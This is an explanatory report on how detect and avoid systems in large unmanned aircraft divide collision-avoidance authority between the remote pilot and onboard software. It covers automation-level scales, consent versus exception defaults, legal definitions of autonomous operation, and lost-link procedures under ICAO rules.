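# Human authority and automatic collision avoidance in unmanned aircraft that lose contact with their pilot

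## How does an unmanned aircraft avoid other aircraft, and what does its pilot do?

Larger unmanned aircraft, which share the sky with airliners and private planes, have a remote pilot who follows the flight on screens in a ground control station and sends commands by radio. When another aircraft comes too close, sensors and software detect it and work out which manoeuvres would help, and the remote pilot normally picks one and orders it. This all has to happen within a minute or two, sometimes much less, and the radio link may be slow or lost at the time. Designers and regulators therefore have to decide beforehand when the aircraft may manoeuvre without its pilot's approval, and what should happen if the pilot answers late, doesn't answer, or refuses.

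The radio connection is the command link (the standards call it the C2 link, for command and control). It carries the pilot's commands up and the aircraft's data down. The traffic picture is already out of date when the pilot sees it, and the pilot's command takes more time to reach the aircraft. A direct radio path to a nearby ground station adds little delay. A path through a geostationary satellite, some 36,000 kilometres up, adds about a quarter of a second in each direction at the speed of light, before any processing. Two aircraft closing at 300 knots come about 500 feet nearer to each other every second. Safety studies count a near mid-air collision when two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and about 100 feet vertically, so one second of delay uses up the whole horizontal margin. If the link fails outright, the aircraft enters a declared state called lost link and follows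 a programmed procedure.

### From see and avoid to detect and avoid

Every pilot has a duty to look out for other aircraft and keep out of their way, even while an air traffic controller is also keeping them apart. The international Rules of the Air and the US flight rules both rest on this duty, known as "see and avoid", and both assume a pilot at a cockpit window, which a remote pilot doesn't have. Bleakley and Sunil explain in *Testing Operating Procedures for Large UAS with Detect and Avoid Capabilities* that video relayed from the aircraft helps with finding a runway but is not good enough for spotting traffic on a collision course. Bleakley works for General Atomics, which builds large unmanned aircraft and paid for the simulations in that paper. Without a substitute for the pilot's eyes, large unmanned aircraft have to stay in airspace set aside for them or in airspace where controllers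 direct all traffic, which shuts them out of most civil airspace.

Detect and avoid systems use sensors, software and displays in place of a pilot looking out for other aircraft. A typical system has three sources of data. It interrogates other aircraft's transponders, radio devices that reply with identity and height, at ranges of about 40 miles. It receives the positions that many aircraft broadcast, from up to 100 miles away. It also carries a radar to detect the rest, such as a glider or an old light aircraft with no working transponder. The radar is the weakest of the three sources. It has to reach only about 6 miles, it covers 110 degrees to either side of the nose and 15 degrees above and below, and reflections from the ground interfere with it at low altitude.

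The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for civil aviation, divides collision prevention into three layers. The first is planning, mostly before take-off, which keeps routes apart through airways, departure and arrival procedures, and flight plans. The second is separation, in which somebody watches the traffic for conflicts that planning missed and changes a flight path in time to preserve a minimum distance. The third is collision avoidance, which is used only after separation has failed.

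Responsibility for separation depends on the class of airspace. In classes A to C, controllers keep an unmanned aircraft apart from all other traffic. In classes D and E, they separate it only from aircraft flying under instrument rules, and the remote pilot must keep it away from those flying visually. In class G, the remote pilot must keep it away from all other aircraft. The remote pilot of a large unmanned aircraft has two separate jobs, keeping a distance and escaping a collision, and the equipment handles these jobs differently.

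For the first job, the law requires pilots to stay "well clear" of other aircraft and leaves the distance to their judgement, but software needs numerical limits. In *Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Flight Test Results with ACAS Xr*, Rorie and Smith list the limits for flight en route from DO-365, the US detect and avoid standard published by the standards body RTCA. An aircraft loses well clear when three conditions hold at once: the predicted horizontal miss distance from the other aircraft, called the intruder, is under 4,000 feet, the height difference is under 450 feet, and a quantity called modified tau is under 35 seconds.

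Plain tau is the distance between two aircraft divided by their closing speed, which gives the time to collision if they fly straight at each other. It works badly in a slow overtake. An intruder 600 feet away and closing at 5 feet per second has a tau of two minutes, although it is dangerously near. Modified tau corrects for this with a protected radius D, here 4,000 feet:

modified tau = (r² − D²) / (r × c)

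where r is the horizontal distance and c the closing speed. As r shrinks to D the result falls to zero whatever the closing speed, and inside that radius the time limit always counts as broken. Around airports, where aircraft routinely fly close together, the standard drops the time limit and reduces the horizontal distance to 1,500 feet, to spare pilots needless alerts. Intruders without transponders have a well clear definition of their own, as FAA's *TSO-C212a*, a draft radar specification from the US Federal Aviation Administration, notes.

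### Guidance that suggests and guidance that directs

To help the pilot stay well clear, the display shows coloured bands on a compass ring and an altitude scale. The bands cover headings and heights that would lead into a conflict, and any gaps between them show the ones that would avoid it. Rorie and Fern, in *An Interoperability Concept for Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Systems*, call such guidance "suggestive" because it offers a range of options and leaves the choice to the pilot, who must also follow the right-of-way rules. Once the aircraft can no longer stay well clear, every heading and height turns red, so the display shows no options when the pilot most needs to move. Researchers therefore added a second kind of guidance, to regain well clear, which highlights the narrow range of headings or heights that would create the most separation from the other aircraft.

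A resolution advisory specifies the manoeuvre the pilot should fly, such as a climb at a stated rate. Most such advisories today come from TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which entered service on airliners in 1990. ICAO requires it on turbine aircraft that carry more than 19 passengers or weigh more than 5,700 kilograms. TCAS II estimates the time until the intruder is closest and the time until the two aircraft reach the same height, and issues an advisory when both fall below set thresholds. Its advisories are only vertical: climb, descend, level off, or hold the present rate. It can issue them only if the intruder's transponder reports height. TCAS II cannot detect an aircraft without a transponder, so it can direct a climb into one.

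When both aircraft carry such a system, they coordinate their manoeuvres. If the software on one selects a descent, it sends the other a message not to pass below. *A Review of Detect and Avoid Standards for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Riedel, 2025) reports simulations in which two equipped aircraft that failed to coordinate were more likely to collide than a pair with only one aircraft equipped. A remote pilot who flies against an advisory may therefore undo one aircraft's part of a coordinated manoeuvre.

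Engineers designed TCAS II and detect and avoid separately, so the two can conflict when an aircraft carries both. The bands might favour a climb seconds before TCAS II orders a descent. An RTCA workshop worked out rules for combining the systems, and Rorie and Fern tested the result with pilots. The display always shows an advisory that calls for a manoeuvre, and gives it priority. It hides the vertical part of the regain guidance for any intruder with a transponder, so that no advisory reverses a climb the pilot has just begun. It also omits the preliminary TCAS II alert, because that alert prompts a pilot to look out of the window and an unmanned aircraft has no pilot on board to do so.

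The newer system, ACAS Xu, does both jobs. It is the version for large unmanned aircraft in the ACAS X family, the FAA's successors to TCAS. It uses radar data as well as transponder replies and broadcast positions, so it can issue advisories against all traffic, and it can direct turns as well as climbs and descents. TCAS II follows hand-written rules, whereas ACAS X uses advisories computed in advance. Its developers modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a situation that changes partly by chance and partly through the actions taken in it. They then used dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of an encounter, to find the best advisory for each combination of positions and speeds. They stored the results in a large table, and in flight the software looks up the entry that matches the current situation.

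DO-365 sorts equipment into classes according to these capabilities. Bleakley and Sunil set them out as follows.

| Class | Equipment | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and avoid on the aircraft | Suggestive guidance, both for staying well clear and for avoiding a collision |
| 2 | The same, with TCAS II | Vertical resolution advisories against traffic with transponders |
| 3 | The same, with ACAS Xu | Vertical and horizontal resolution advisories against all traffic |
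| 5 | Additional software | Alerts and guidance near airports |
| 6 and 7 | Additional ground-based surveillance, with processing on the aircraft (6) or on the ground (7) | Detection of aircraft without transponders near airports |
| 8 | A system based on the ground | Suggestive guidance inside the area the ground sensors cover |

The difference between class 1 and the next two classes affects the pilot's authority. A class 1 aircraft has no system that specifies a single escape manoeuvre, so someone has to choose one.

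### One encounter, second by second

Suppose a class 2 aircraft is in cruise and an intruder with a transponder is flying straight at it at the same height, with a closing speed of 300 knots. The formula for modified tau then puts the loss of well clear at a distance of 3.1 nautical miles, 37 seconds before the two would meet. The other events occur around that point.

| Event | Before loss of well clear | Before the aircraft would meet | Distance apart |
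|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective alert, at the earliest | 75 seconds | 112 seconds | 9.3 nautical miles |
| Warning alert, at the earliest | 55 seconds | 92 seconds | 7.6 nautical miles |
| Loss of well clear | 0 | 37 seconds | 3.1 nautical miles |
| Resolution advisory | Usually after the loss | About half a minute or less | Under 3 nautical miles |

The corrective alert is yellow and means that the aircraft will lose well clear unless somebody acts. The remote pilot decides what to do, because there is time to study the bands, choose a heading or height, and agree on the change with the air traffic controller before sending the command. The link adds a delay in each direction, but a second or two does little harm when the margin is more than a minute.

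At the warning alert, the display turns red. The pilot still chooses the manoeuvre but no longer has time to clear it with the controller first. The time left has to cover noticing the alert, picking a gap between the bands, entering the command and the link delay. If the pilot does nothing, a class 2 aircraft still has a further layer of protection, but a class 1 aircraft has no further directive layer.

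The pilot must comply with a resolution advisory within five seconds, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. That figure comes from crewed aviation, where it covers hearing the order and moving the controls. For a remote pilot on a satellite link, at least half a second of that time is lost while the advisory travels to the ground and the response travels back. How quickly remote pilots respond has to be measured by experiment. The aircraft can also follow the advisory automatically, without relying on the link, as the simulated aircraft did in Bleakley and Sunil's latest experiments. ACAS Xu produces the outputs that an autopilot would need for this, but Riedel points out that its standard, DO-386, does not cover automatic manoeuvring.

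Pilots often have less time in real encounters than in this one. The 75 and 55 seconds are the earliest times for an alert. DO-365 defines one zone where the system must alert and another where an alert counts as a nuisance and is forbidden. Between them, the designer has some freedom over when the system alerts, subject to a minimum average warning time. If an intruder turns or climbs suddenly, the early stages may not occur. An intruder without a transponder may first appear at the edge of radar range, and two aircraft closing at 300 knots cover 6 nautical miles in 72 seconds. ACAS Xu also issues no separate warning alert, so the pilot gets the yellow alert and then the advisory. DO-365 accepts this because the combination has met the safety targets.

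Those targets are risk ratios. Developers simulate a large set of encounters, drawn from models of real traffic, with and without the system. They divide the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system by the probability without it, so a ratio of 0.1 would mean that the system reduces the probability by 90%. They calculate a separate ratio for losses of well clear.

### Standards and aircraft in late 2026

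RTCA published the first DO-365 in 2017. The current edition, DO-365C Change 1, dates from March 2025, and DO-386 dates from December 2020. The FAA put both to use in February 2026 through TSO-C211a, according to a March status report from the agency (FAA, 2026). A technical standard order (TSO) sets the minimum performance a manufacturer must demonstrate to get equipment approved. It does not by itself permit anyone to install the equipment on a particular aircraft or fly with it.

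The FAA's advisory circular on detect and avoid, which will guide applicants, has been delayed. In March the agency expected to finish it by June 2027, but the June report from the FAA (2026) moved the estimate to June 2028. RTCA was then still working on the next edition, DO-365D, and on the standard for ACAS Xr, the version for helicopters and similar aircraft.

Europe has a separate standard from the industry body EUROCAE, *Minimum Aviation System Performance Standards For Detect And Avoid Traffic* (2024). The November 2024 edition covers all airspace classes from A to G, whereas the standard previously covered only A to C. It sets requirements for the whole system, and in 2025 EUROCAE was still drafting the detailed companion standard for equipment. The UK Civil Aviation Authority is testing its own framework. Its *Detect and Avoid* page describes a second version of the policy concept,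 which applicants may already use to support individual authorisations during the trial. ASTM International's *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025) covers small drones at low altitude.

Standards for detect and avoid equipment have been approved, but approved equipment is harder to find. Unmanned Airspace's *FAA releases TSOs for detect and avoid and air-to-air radar systems* reports that when the FAA released its new order, the chief executive of Reliable Robotics, a US company that develops automated aircraft, welcomed it as a framework for certifying the company's own detect and avoid system. That system was therefore not yet certified under the order in early 2026, and it is unclear whether any manufacturer has obtained approval since.

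Some large unmanned aircraft already fly among other traffic under military authority. In August 2025 an MQ-9B SeaGuardian, a long-range surveillance aircraft from General Atomics, flew from California to Washington state using its detect and avoid system. According to The Aviationist's *MQ-9B SeaGuardian Flies in U.S. Airspace Like Piloted Aircraft* (2025), the US Navy said this was the first time the aircraft had operated in US airspace like a piloted one, without the special handling unmanned flights usually need. The Royal Air Force's version, the Protector, received a British military type certificate the same year. GA-ASI, the General Atomics division that builds it, says the certificate allows routine flights in civil airspace from bases in the United Kingdom. The certificate covers the aircraft as a whole and is not a civil approval of its detect and avoid system.

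## How are levels of authority between pilot and aircraft defined?

The equipment classes in DO-365 describe what an aircraft can detect and calculate, but they don't specify whether the pilot or the software decides what to do. Two aircraft with the same ACAS Xu software can therefore behave differently in the same encounter. One holds its course until the pilot approves a climb, while the other climbs at once but lets the pilot cancel. Engineers call the rule behind this difference a level of authority. It specifies whether the pilot or the software chooses the action, whether the action goes ahead if the pilot does nothing, and whether the pilot can stop it before it begins or while it is under way.

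The answers to the three questions can vary independently. A pilot who programs a lost-link route before take-off has chosen every turn, yet cannot stop the aircraft from flying it once the link has failed. Several published scales number the combinations of answers, but they differ in how many combinations they distinguish and in which of the three questions they cover.

### The main scales

Many scales used in aviation go back to one from undersea work. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control distant underwater vehicles and their manipulators. Their scale has ten levels:

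1. The human does the whole job, up to handing it to the computer to carry out.
2. The computer works out the options.
3. The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the human need not follow.
4. The computer selects an action, and the human may or may not perform it.
5. The computer selects an action and performs it if the human approves.
6. The computer selects an action and announces it early enough for the human to stop it.
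7. The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and reports only if the human asks.
9. The computer does the whole job and decides whether to report.
10. The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to report.

This scale defines exactly what happens when the human does not respond. The automation takes no action at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. The scale is less exact about whether the human can stop an action that has already begun. Levels 7 to 10 differ mainly in what the human learns afterwards, and a pilot who learns that the aircraft is climbing may or may not be able to stop the climb.

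The British PACT scale (Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks) has six levels. Melega (2014), in *Autonomous Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, gives a version for unmanned aircraft. At level 0 the pilot has full control. At level 1 the aircraft gives advice when the pilot asks for it, and at level 2 it gives advice without being asked. At level 3 the aircraft proposes actions and the pilot accepts or rejects them. At level 4 the aircraft acts unless the pilot revokes the action, and at level 5 it has full control. Melega notes that some versions subdivide levels 4 and 5 to separate approval, veto and reporting. Without that subdivision, "PACT 4" doesn't specify whether the pilot can revoke a manoeuvre before it starts or only during it.

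Melega's thesis also contains an eight-level scale from earlier research on collision avoidance. At level 1 the system offers no help, at level 2 it shows options, and at level 3 it presents one option and leaves the pilot to decide when to carry it out. At level 4 it needs the pilot's approval, and at level 5 it acts unless the pilot vetoes the action within a limited time. At levels 6 to 8 it acts immediately. It informs the pilot at level 6, does so only on request at level 7, and ignores the pilot at level 8. The pilot can still cancel a manoeuvre in progress at levels 6 and 7.

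The Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS, 2023), a group of aviation regulators, published a method for assessing the automation of each function of an unmanned aircraft. It rates each function as manual operation (0), assisted operation (1), task reduction (2), supervised automation (3), management by exception (4) or full automation (5). At level 3 the human watches the function and steps in when necessary. At level 4 the human relies on the machine to raise an alert, and at level 5 the human cannot intervene.

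The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) has a very similar scale in its general guidance, *Unmanned Aircraft System Operations in UK Airspace* (2024). At level 4, the remote pilot no longer receives flight information, only information about whether the operation is meeting its objectives. Yet the accompanying table makes a "fall back ready" human responsible when the system fails. That person would first have to find out where the aircraft is and what is near it, which could easily take longer than the encounter lasts.

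The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wrote its levels for software that uses machine learning. Level 1 software assists a person who still makes the decisions, and EASA describes Level 2 systems as making decisions automatically under human oversight. A proposed third issue of the guidance adds Level 3, advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. ACAS Xu may fall outside these levels because its developers did not train its table on data. But the proposed issue also extends the guidance to other techniques, including reinforcement learning, which has more in common with the methods behind ACAS Xu.

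The table sorts these scales by the three questions.

| Who chooses the action? | What does silence mean? | Can the human stop it? | Sheridan and Verplank | PACT | Melega | JARUS and CAA | EASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The human, with or without suggestions | No action | Yes, by not starting it | 1–4 | 0–2 | 1–3 | 0–1 | 1 |
| The machine, subject to approval | No | Yes, by withholding approval | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1–2 |
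| The machine, after a chance to object | Yes | Yes, before it begins | 6 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| The machine, immediately | Yes | Only once it has begun | 7–10, though the scale leaves stopping open | 4 | 6–7 | 3–4 | 2–3 |
| The machine alone | Nothing, since an answer has no effect | No | – | 5 | 8 | 5 | 3 |

The regulators' entries are approximate, because none of the three defines its levels by whether the aircraft must wait for approval before acting. This is a serious gap for collision avoidance, because the pilot may well not answer in time.

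### From consent to exception

Under management by consent, the machine acts only after the human approves, while under management by exception it acts unless the human objects. The change comes between levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, between 3 and 4 on the PACT scale, and between 4 and 5 on Melega's. (JARUS uses the name "management by exception" only for its level 4, but its level 3 also fits the definition given here.) Most other steps on these scales change how much help or information the pilot receives. This step determines whether the aircraft acts or waits when the pilot doesn't respond because they are slow, distracted or cut off.

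A pilot who does not respond may have studied the display and agreed, missed the alert, been busy with the controller, or sent an answer that never arrived. The software can detect a failed link but cannot distinguish agreement from inattention, so the designer has to choose a default that gives acceptable results in all these cases.

A small calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let n be the probability that the proposed manoeuvre is really necessary, C the cost of failing to make it, and M the cost of making it needlessly. When no answer comes, an aircraft under consent flies on, at an average cost of n × C. An aircraft under exception manoeuvres anyway, at an average cost of (1 − n) × M. Exception is the better default when

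n × C > (1 − n) × M

If only one manoeuvre in ten is necessary, manoeuvring is the better default only when missing a necessary manoeuvre does more than nine times as much harm as making a needless one. The choice of default matters more when pilots often fail to answer, but this doesn't change which default is better.

The quantities change as the aircraft approach each other. Early on, n is low because many conflicts would resolve without action, and C is low because a missed chance to act leaves later ones. Half a minute before impact, both are high. M is never zero, since a needless climb may take the aircraft off its assigned altitude and towards other traffic. Melega argues for involving the pilot when there is time, because the pilot can spot a false alarm and may know things the software cannot take into account, such as a new instruction from air traffic control.

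The calculation assumes that pilots answer equally well under both rules, which is doubtful. Melega describes a dilemma between controlling and monitoring, in which a pilot who has to approve everything may become overloaded, while one who only watches may become bored and less attentive. If the exception rule makes pilots less likely to catch a bad manoeuvre, its results will be worse than calculated.

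The time a pilot has to veto an action matters as much as the level of authority. If that time is shorter than the link delay plus the time the pilot needs to understand the situation, the pilot cannot use the veto, and an aircraft nominally at Melega's level 5 behaves as if it were at level 6.

Some systems start acting and ask for human confirmation at the same time. Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer (2020), in *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions*, describe rescue drones that search rivers. A drone that detects a possible victim begins to track the person while asking a human to confirm the sighting. This is management by exception, and it is easy to accept because a mistaken start does little harm. If the human says no, the drone resumes its search. An avoidance manoeuvre is harder to reverse. A few seconds into a climb, the aircraft has a new vertical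 speed, the other aircraft may have coordinated its own manoeuvre with it, and reversing could be worse than continuing.

### A level for each function

Critics of these scales object that a single number is too coarse to describe a whole machine. The scale used in Gunetti's thesis, *An Intelligent Agent Based Autonomous Mission Management System for UAVs* (2011), is a good example. The researcher Clough proposed it in 2002, and it runs from 0 for a remotely controlled vehicle to 10 for a fully autonomous one. Levels 2 to 5 mostly concern what a single aircraft can do, such as diagnose its own faults and revise its flight plan, and levels 6 to 10 concern teams of aircraft. The Predator of 1996 and the Global Hawk of 2004, both large military aircraft, are rated between 1 and 2.

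Gunetti built mission management software, tested it in simulation, and rated it above level 4, provided that other systems supplied the fault detection and sensor processing it lacked. But the software could not predict a collision with a moving object, since it planned routes using only the current positions of threats. An aircraft can thus score far above a Global Hawk on this scale and still be unable to avoid collisions with other aircraft, which is the purpose of detect and avoid. Gunetti concedes that the scale is not linear and that its general descriptions always leave some uncertainty about the right level.

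The same problem exists at the bottom of the scales. *ASCOS certification case study* (Delaigue, Heckmann and colleagues, 2015) defines three modes for an unmanned aircraft with an automatic system for managing failures. In the lowest, "manned mode", the remote pilot flies and the failure management system is off. Even then, the aircraft may switch by itself to an emergency electrical supply when the normal one fails. Restoring power should not have to wait for a pilot's approval, and this one automatic function does not make the aircraft as a whole autonomous.

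Levels of authority are usually defined separately for each function. Melega divides collision avoidance into three functions: detecting traffic, assessing the risk of conflict, and working out and flying the avoiding manoeuvre. Each function is followed by a switch that lets the process continue only when closed. The pilot can close an open switch, or a timer can close it if the pilot does nothing. For instance, the pilot might have to confirm that a radar contact is a real aircraft, after which the software assesses the conflict and manoeuvres without further approval.

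The functions run in sequence, so a low level for one can keep the later ones from running. For example, if the manoeuvre is at level 6, the aircraft flies it immediately, but if detection is at level 4, the pilot must first confirm each contact. If the pilot does not respond, the process never reaches the manoeuvre. Melega therefore notes that the system still works after a link failure only if all three functions are above level 4. With eight levels for each function, 64 of the 512 possible combinations meet this condition. A statement that an aircraft "avoids collisions automatically" is therefore incomplete unless it also covers detection and assessment.

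The JARUS method also assesses functions separately, and the CAA's table has separate rows for controlling the aircraft, responding to objects and events, and taking over after a failure. This addresses the complaint that levels are too coarse, but it makes the description harder for a pilot to remember under pressure.

Finer levels still don't measure how well the human or the software performs. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA proposes to classify AI systems by their level of authority and to use their effect on safety as an additional criterion for how much assurance a developer must provide. In a paper submitted to ICAO in 2026, EASA adds that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, because the human also needs training, alerts, and ways to override the system and recover from its failures.

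### One encounter at several levels

The head-on encounter described earlier shows that levels of authority can differ between actions as well as between functions. At the corrective alert, up to 112 seconds before the aircraft would meet, the pilot uses the coloured bands to help choose a heading or height. This is level 2 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. If the pilot does not respond, the aircraft holds its course. This is acceptable because there will be later chances to avoid the intruder, and because a change of course normally has to fit a controller's plan.

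At the warning alert, up to 92 seconds before the aircraft would meet, a turn to stay well clear becomes urgent. A designer could leave this decision at level 2, raise it to level 5 so that the pilot only has to approve a proposed turn, or raise it to level 6 so that the aircraft turns unless the pilot objects. Levels 5 and 6 require software that selects one particular turn, which the designer of a class 1 aircraft would have to add.

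The climb comes in the last half minute. If the remote pilot flies the resolution advisory by hand, the climb is at level 4, because the computer has selected the action and the human performs it. Sheridan and Verplank's definition of that level lets the human decline the action, but aviation rules normally require the pilot to comply. The level describes what the machine can do without the human and does not set the pilot's duties. If the autopilot follows the advisory and informs the pilot, as in the General Atomics simulations, the climb is at level 7 (level 6 for Melega, if the pilot can cancel it).

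One aircraft can reasonably use all of these levels within two minutes. The pilot controls the early course change, the turn may need the pilot's approval or allow a veto, and the climb is automatic. The pilot must know which rule applies at each moment, because doing nothing safely refuses a proposed turn under consent but accepts it under exception.

### Levels that rise during a flight

The simplest arrangement is a fixed level of authority for each action, which the pilot can learn once and rely on. It works badly at either extreme. If every action requires the pilot's consent, an aircraft that has lost its link stays on course toward the intruder because it can't receive approval to turn. If every action is managed by exception, meaning the aircraft acts unless the pilot objects, it makes many early course changes that a pilot would have rejected.

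Alternatively, the aircraft's level of authority can rise when danger is close. The CAA's guidance explicitly allows a system's authority over navigation to vary during a flight with the hazards the aircraft faces and the time a human has to intervene. In clear airspace, a person might initiate every change to the flight plan. When terrain or another aircraft is an immediate danger and signal delay leaves too little time for a human response, the aircraft must respond on its own, with full authority if necessary. The CAA does not prescribe when the change happens, which depends on how long the aircraft can wait and still avoid a collision.

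Link failure is the other common trigger. Melega proposes a function that reconfigures the system to operate autonomously when the data link is lost. Alternatively, a designer can set detection, assessment and avoidance permanently at level 5 or above, so that nothing needs to change when the link fails. Reconfiguration keeps the pilot's approval in place during normal flight, but relies on the aircraft to recognise the failure quickly and correctly. The permanent setting removes that reliance by letting the aircraft act unless the pilot vetoes the action. After a link failure, however, the veto period runs out and the aircraft proceeds as if the pilot had agreed, even though the pilot had no means of objecting.

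Any change in the level of authority must also be sent to the pilot over the same delayed link. For a fraction of a second or longer, the aircraft may already be acting on its own authority while the display on the ground still shows a request for approval. A late approval does no harm, but if the pilot refuses, the aircraft will already have begun to manoeuvre when the refusal arrives, and the designer needs a rule for how it should respond.

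In most designs with named levels or modes, a human switches between them. In the rescue system that Agrawal and colleagues describe, each drone has a role with a set of permissions, which the software checks before it makes a decision. A drone that may track a victim without confirmation has more autonomy than one that needs confirmation. The human can grant or withdraw permissions during the mission, for example when the drone's image recognition has not been trained for the weather. Delaigue and colleagues allow for intermediate modes suited to the weather or the type of airspace. In their autonomous mode, the remote pilot serves as a backup and can return to manned mode at any time.

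One idea from Agrawal and colleagues comes close to an aircraft that changes its own permissions. It arose in discussions with the US Navy about sailors who fall overboard. Drones normally fly home when their batteries run low. A drone that had found the sailor, with no other drone or rescuer nearby, would automatically switch off this return function, stay until its power ran out, and land on the water as a beacon. A human could switch the function back on. The change follows a rule that people wrote beforehand, as does Melega's reconfiguration after link loss. Neither work describes an aircraft that moves itself up a numbered scale as a collision approaches and down again afterwards. The CAA's guidance would allow such a design but doesn't specify one.

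### "Autonomous operation" in law

UK law uses a much simpler test than the engineering scales. The UK regulation for unmanned aircraft, inherited from the European Union and published with official guidance in the CAA's *UK Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), defines an autonomous operation as one in which the aircraft operates "without the remote pilot being able to intervene". This definition covers only the last of the three questions, whether the human can stop the action. It does not depend on who chooses the action or what the human's silence means.

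Under the legal definition, an aircraft that selects and begins every avoiding manoeuvre by itself is not in autonomous operation as long as the pilot can cancel. A simple drone that follows a fixed route and has no receiver is in autonomous operation, although its software makes almost no decisions. On the regulators' scales, only level 5 of JARUS and the CAA clearly matches this definition. Engineers may require a means of intervention even in aircraft they call fully autonomous. Melega cites a classification of flight control modes whose top class is a completely autonomous aircraft, and certification criteria call for a command override in that class too.

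EASA's guidance on the European version of the regulation excludes from autonomous operations any phase of flight in which the pilot cannot intervene because of a lost link or an emergency procedure. Without this exclusion, a literal reading of the definition would make an ordinary remotely piloted flight autonomous once its link failed, because the pilot could no longer intervene. The same software could therefore fly the same climb in two aircraft, with neither pilot able to intervene, and only the flight designed to exclude the pilot would be legally autonomous.

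The exclusion is sensible for an unexpected failure, since otherwise every radio fault would move a flight into a different legal category. It is less convincing when an organisation plans a route through an area where it knows the link will drop out for several minutes, because the pilot's inability to intervene is then part of the plan. For an aircraft that flies automatically, the CAA's guidance also defines the remote pilot as someone who monitors its course while "remaining able to intervene and change the course at any time". Nobody meets that description during a lost link, though someone may still be legally responsible for the flight.

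Delaigue and colleagues call an unmanned aircraft "uncontrolled" only when neither the remote pilot nor the onboard failure management system can manage it, so an aircraft that has lost its link but has working software is still under control. Patchett, Jump and Fisher (2015) similarly argue in *Safety and Certification of Unmanned Air Systems* that the onboard software must make the crucial decisions after a communication failure. The CAA's general principle is that every unmanned aircraft must be under the command of a remote pilot, but in the same guidance it acknowledges that link failure may make full-authority systems necessary.

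A slow link is harder to classify than a lost one. If the pilot's command to cancel a manoeuvre takes two seconds to arrive and the manoeuvre has to begin within one, the command still reaches the aircraft, but too late to prevent the manoeuvre from starting. The legal definition sets no time limit on intervention, so the flight still counts as an ordinary remotely piloted one.

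## What should the aircraft do when its pilot cannot be reached?

Unlike the UK's legal definition of autonomous operation, the international technical rules for the command link count excessive delay as a fault. ICAO adopted these rules in March 2021, and its member states copy them into national law. The Sierra Leone Civil Aviation Authority's *Communication Systems and Procedures Relating to Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems C2 Link* (2024) and the Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's *Aeronautical Telecommunications, Vol VI* (2025) both reproduce the ICAO text and give 26 November 2026 as the date it applies from.

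### From an interruption to a lost link

In the nominal state, the link works well enough for the pilot to manage the flight safely and in time. When the link drops out, breaks up, corrupts data or adds too much delay, the aircraft enters a decision state and a timer starts. If the link recovers before the timer reaches its limit, which ICAO calls the lost link decision time, the aircraft returns to the nominal state. Otherwise it enters the lost link state and follows its programmed procedure.

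The equipment at each end can detect a fault by measuring the time since the last valid message arrived. The Sierra Leone Civil Aviation Authority requires automatic monitoring in both the aircraft and the ground control station, with an alert to the pilot if transmission or reception stops or if too little information gets through. Once the decision time has passed, either the system or the pilot can declare the link lost. When the signal returns, the aircraft stays in the lost link state until the pilot deliberately ends that state. Without this rule, an intermittent link could switch the aircraft back and forth between pilot control and programmed flight.

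If the decision time were very short, the aircraft would change route after every brief loss of signal, and controllers would have to clear the way each time. If it were very long, the aircraft would fly for too long without a pilot or a procedure to follow. The rules give no figure, because the right one depends on the airspace. Sakakeeny, Thipphavong and colleagues report in *Initial Assessment of Lost Command and Control Link Procedures* that an ICAO working paper from 2020 proposed 30 seconds within 30 nautical miles of the departure or arrival airport and 240 seconds elsewhere.

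Both times are long compared with an encounter. In the head-on example with a closing speed of 300 knots, the first alert comes at most 112 seconds before the aircraft would meet. If the link failed in cruise at that moment, the two aircraft would meet 128 seconds before the declaration. Near an airport, 30 seconds could cover the whole period in which a resolution advisory is useful. An aircraft that always responds automatically to its advisories can avoid collisions whatever the state of the link. A design that allows automatic avoidance only after the declaration leaves a gap between the link failure and the declaration. Melega's function for reconfiguring the aircraft after a link failure would have the same gap if engineers tied it to the official decision time.

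### A dead link, a slow link and a silent pilot

A pilot may fail to respond for several reasons, and only some of them start the lost-link procedure.

| Situation | What reaches the aircraft | What reaches the pilot | Does the lost-link procedure start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead link | Nothing | Nothing | Yes, after the decision time |
| Uplink failed | Nothing | Position and traffic data | Yes, after the decision time |
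| Downlink failed | Commands | Nothing | Yes, after the decision time |
| Slow link | Commands, late | Data, late | Only if the delay stays too long for the airspace |
| Working link, silent pilot | Routine signals but no command | Everything | No |

This report follows the FAA's *UAS Lost Link* (2016), a notice to controllers, in counting the failure of either the uplink or the downlink as a lost link. If only the uplink fails, the pilot may see a collision developing on the display but be unable to prevent it. If only the downlink fails, the aircraft still receives the pilot's commands, but the pilot has no current traffic picture to base them on.

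The ICAO text doesn't set a maximum delay for the link. A satellite delay that is acceptable in cruise might be unacceptable near a busy airport. When a link can't carry everything at once, the rules give priority to flight control messages, then to urgent detect and avoid messages, and both go ahead of conversations with air traffic control. This helps the pilot's avoidance command get through, but it can't shorten the time a signal takes to travel to a satellite and back.

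A pilot who stops responding while the link still works is a different problem, because the monitoring equipment detects no fault. Angle of Attack's *Lost Link (LL)* quotes the FAA's glossary, which extends the term "lost link" to cases where the pilot is "unable to effect control of the aircraft". That wording could include a pilot who has fainted, but the aircraft cannot detect this unless the designer adds a way to do so, such as a prompt that the pilot must answer at intervals. Without one, the aircraft's level of authority determines what happens when the pilot does not respond.

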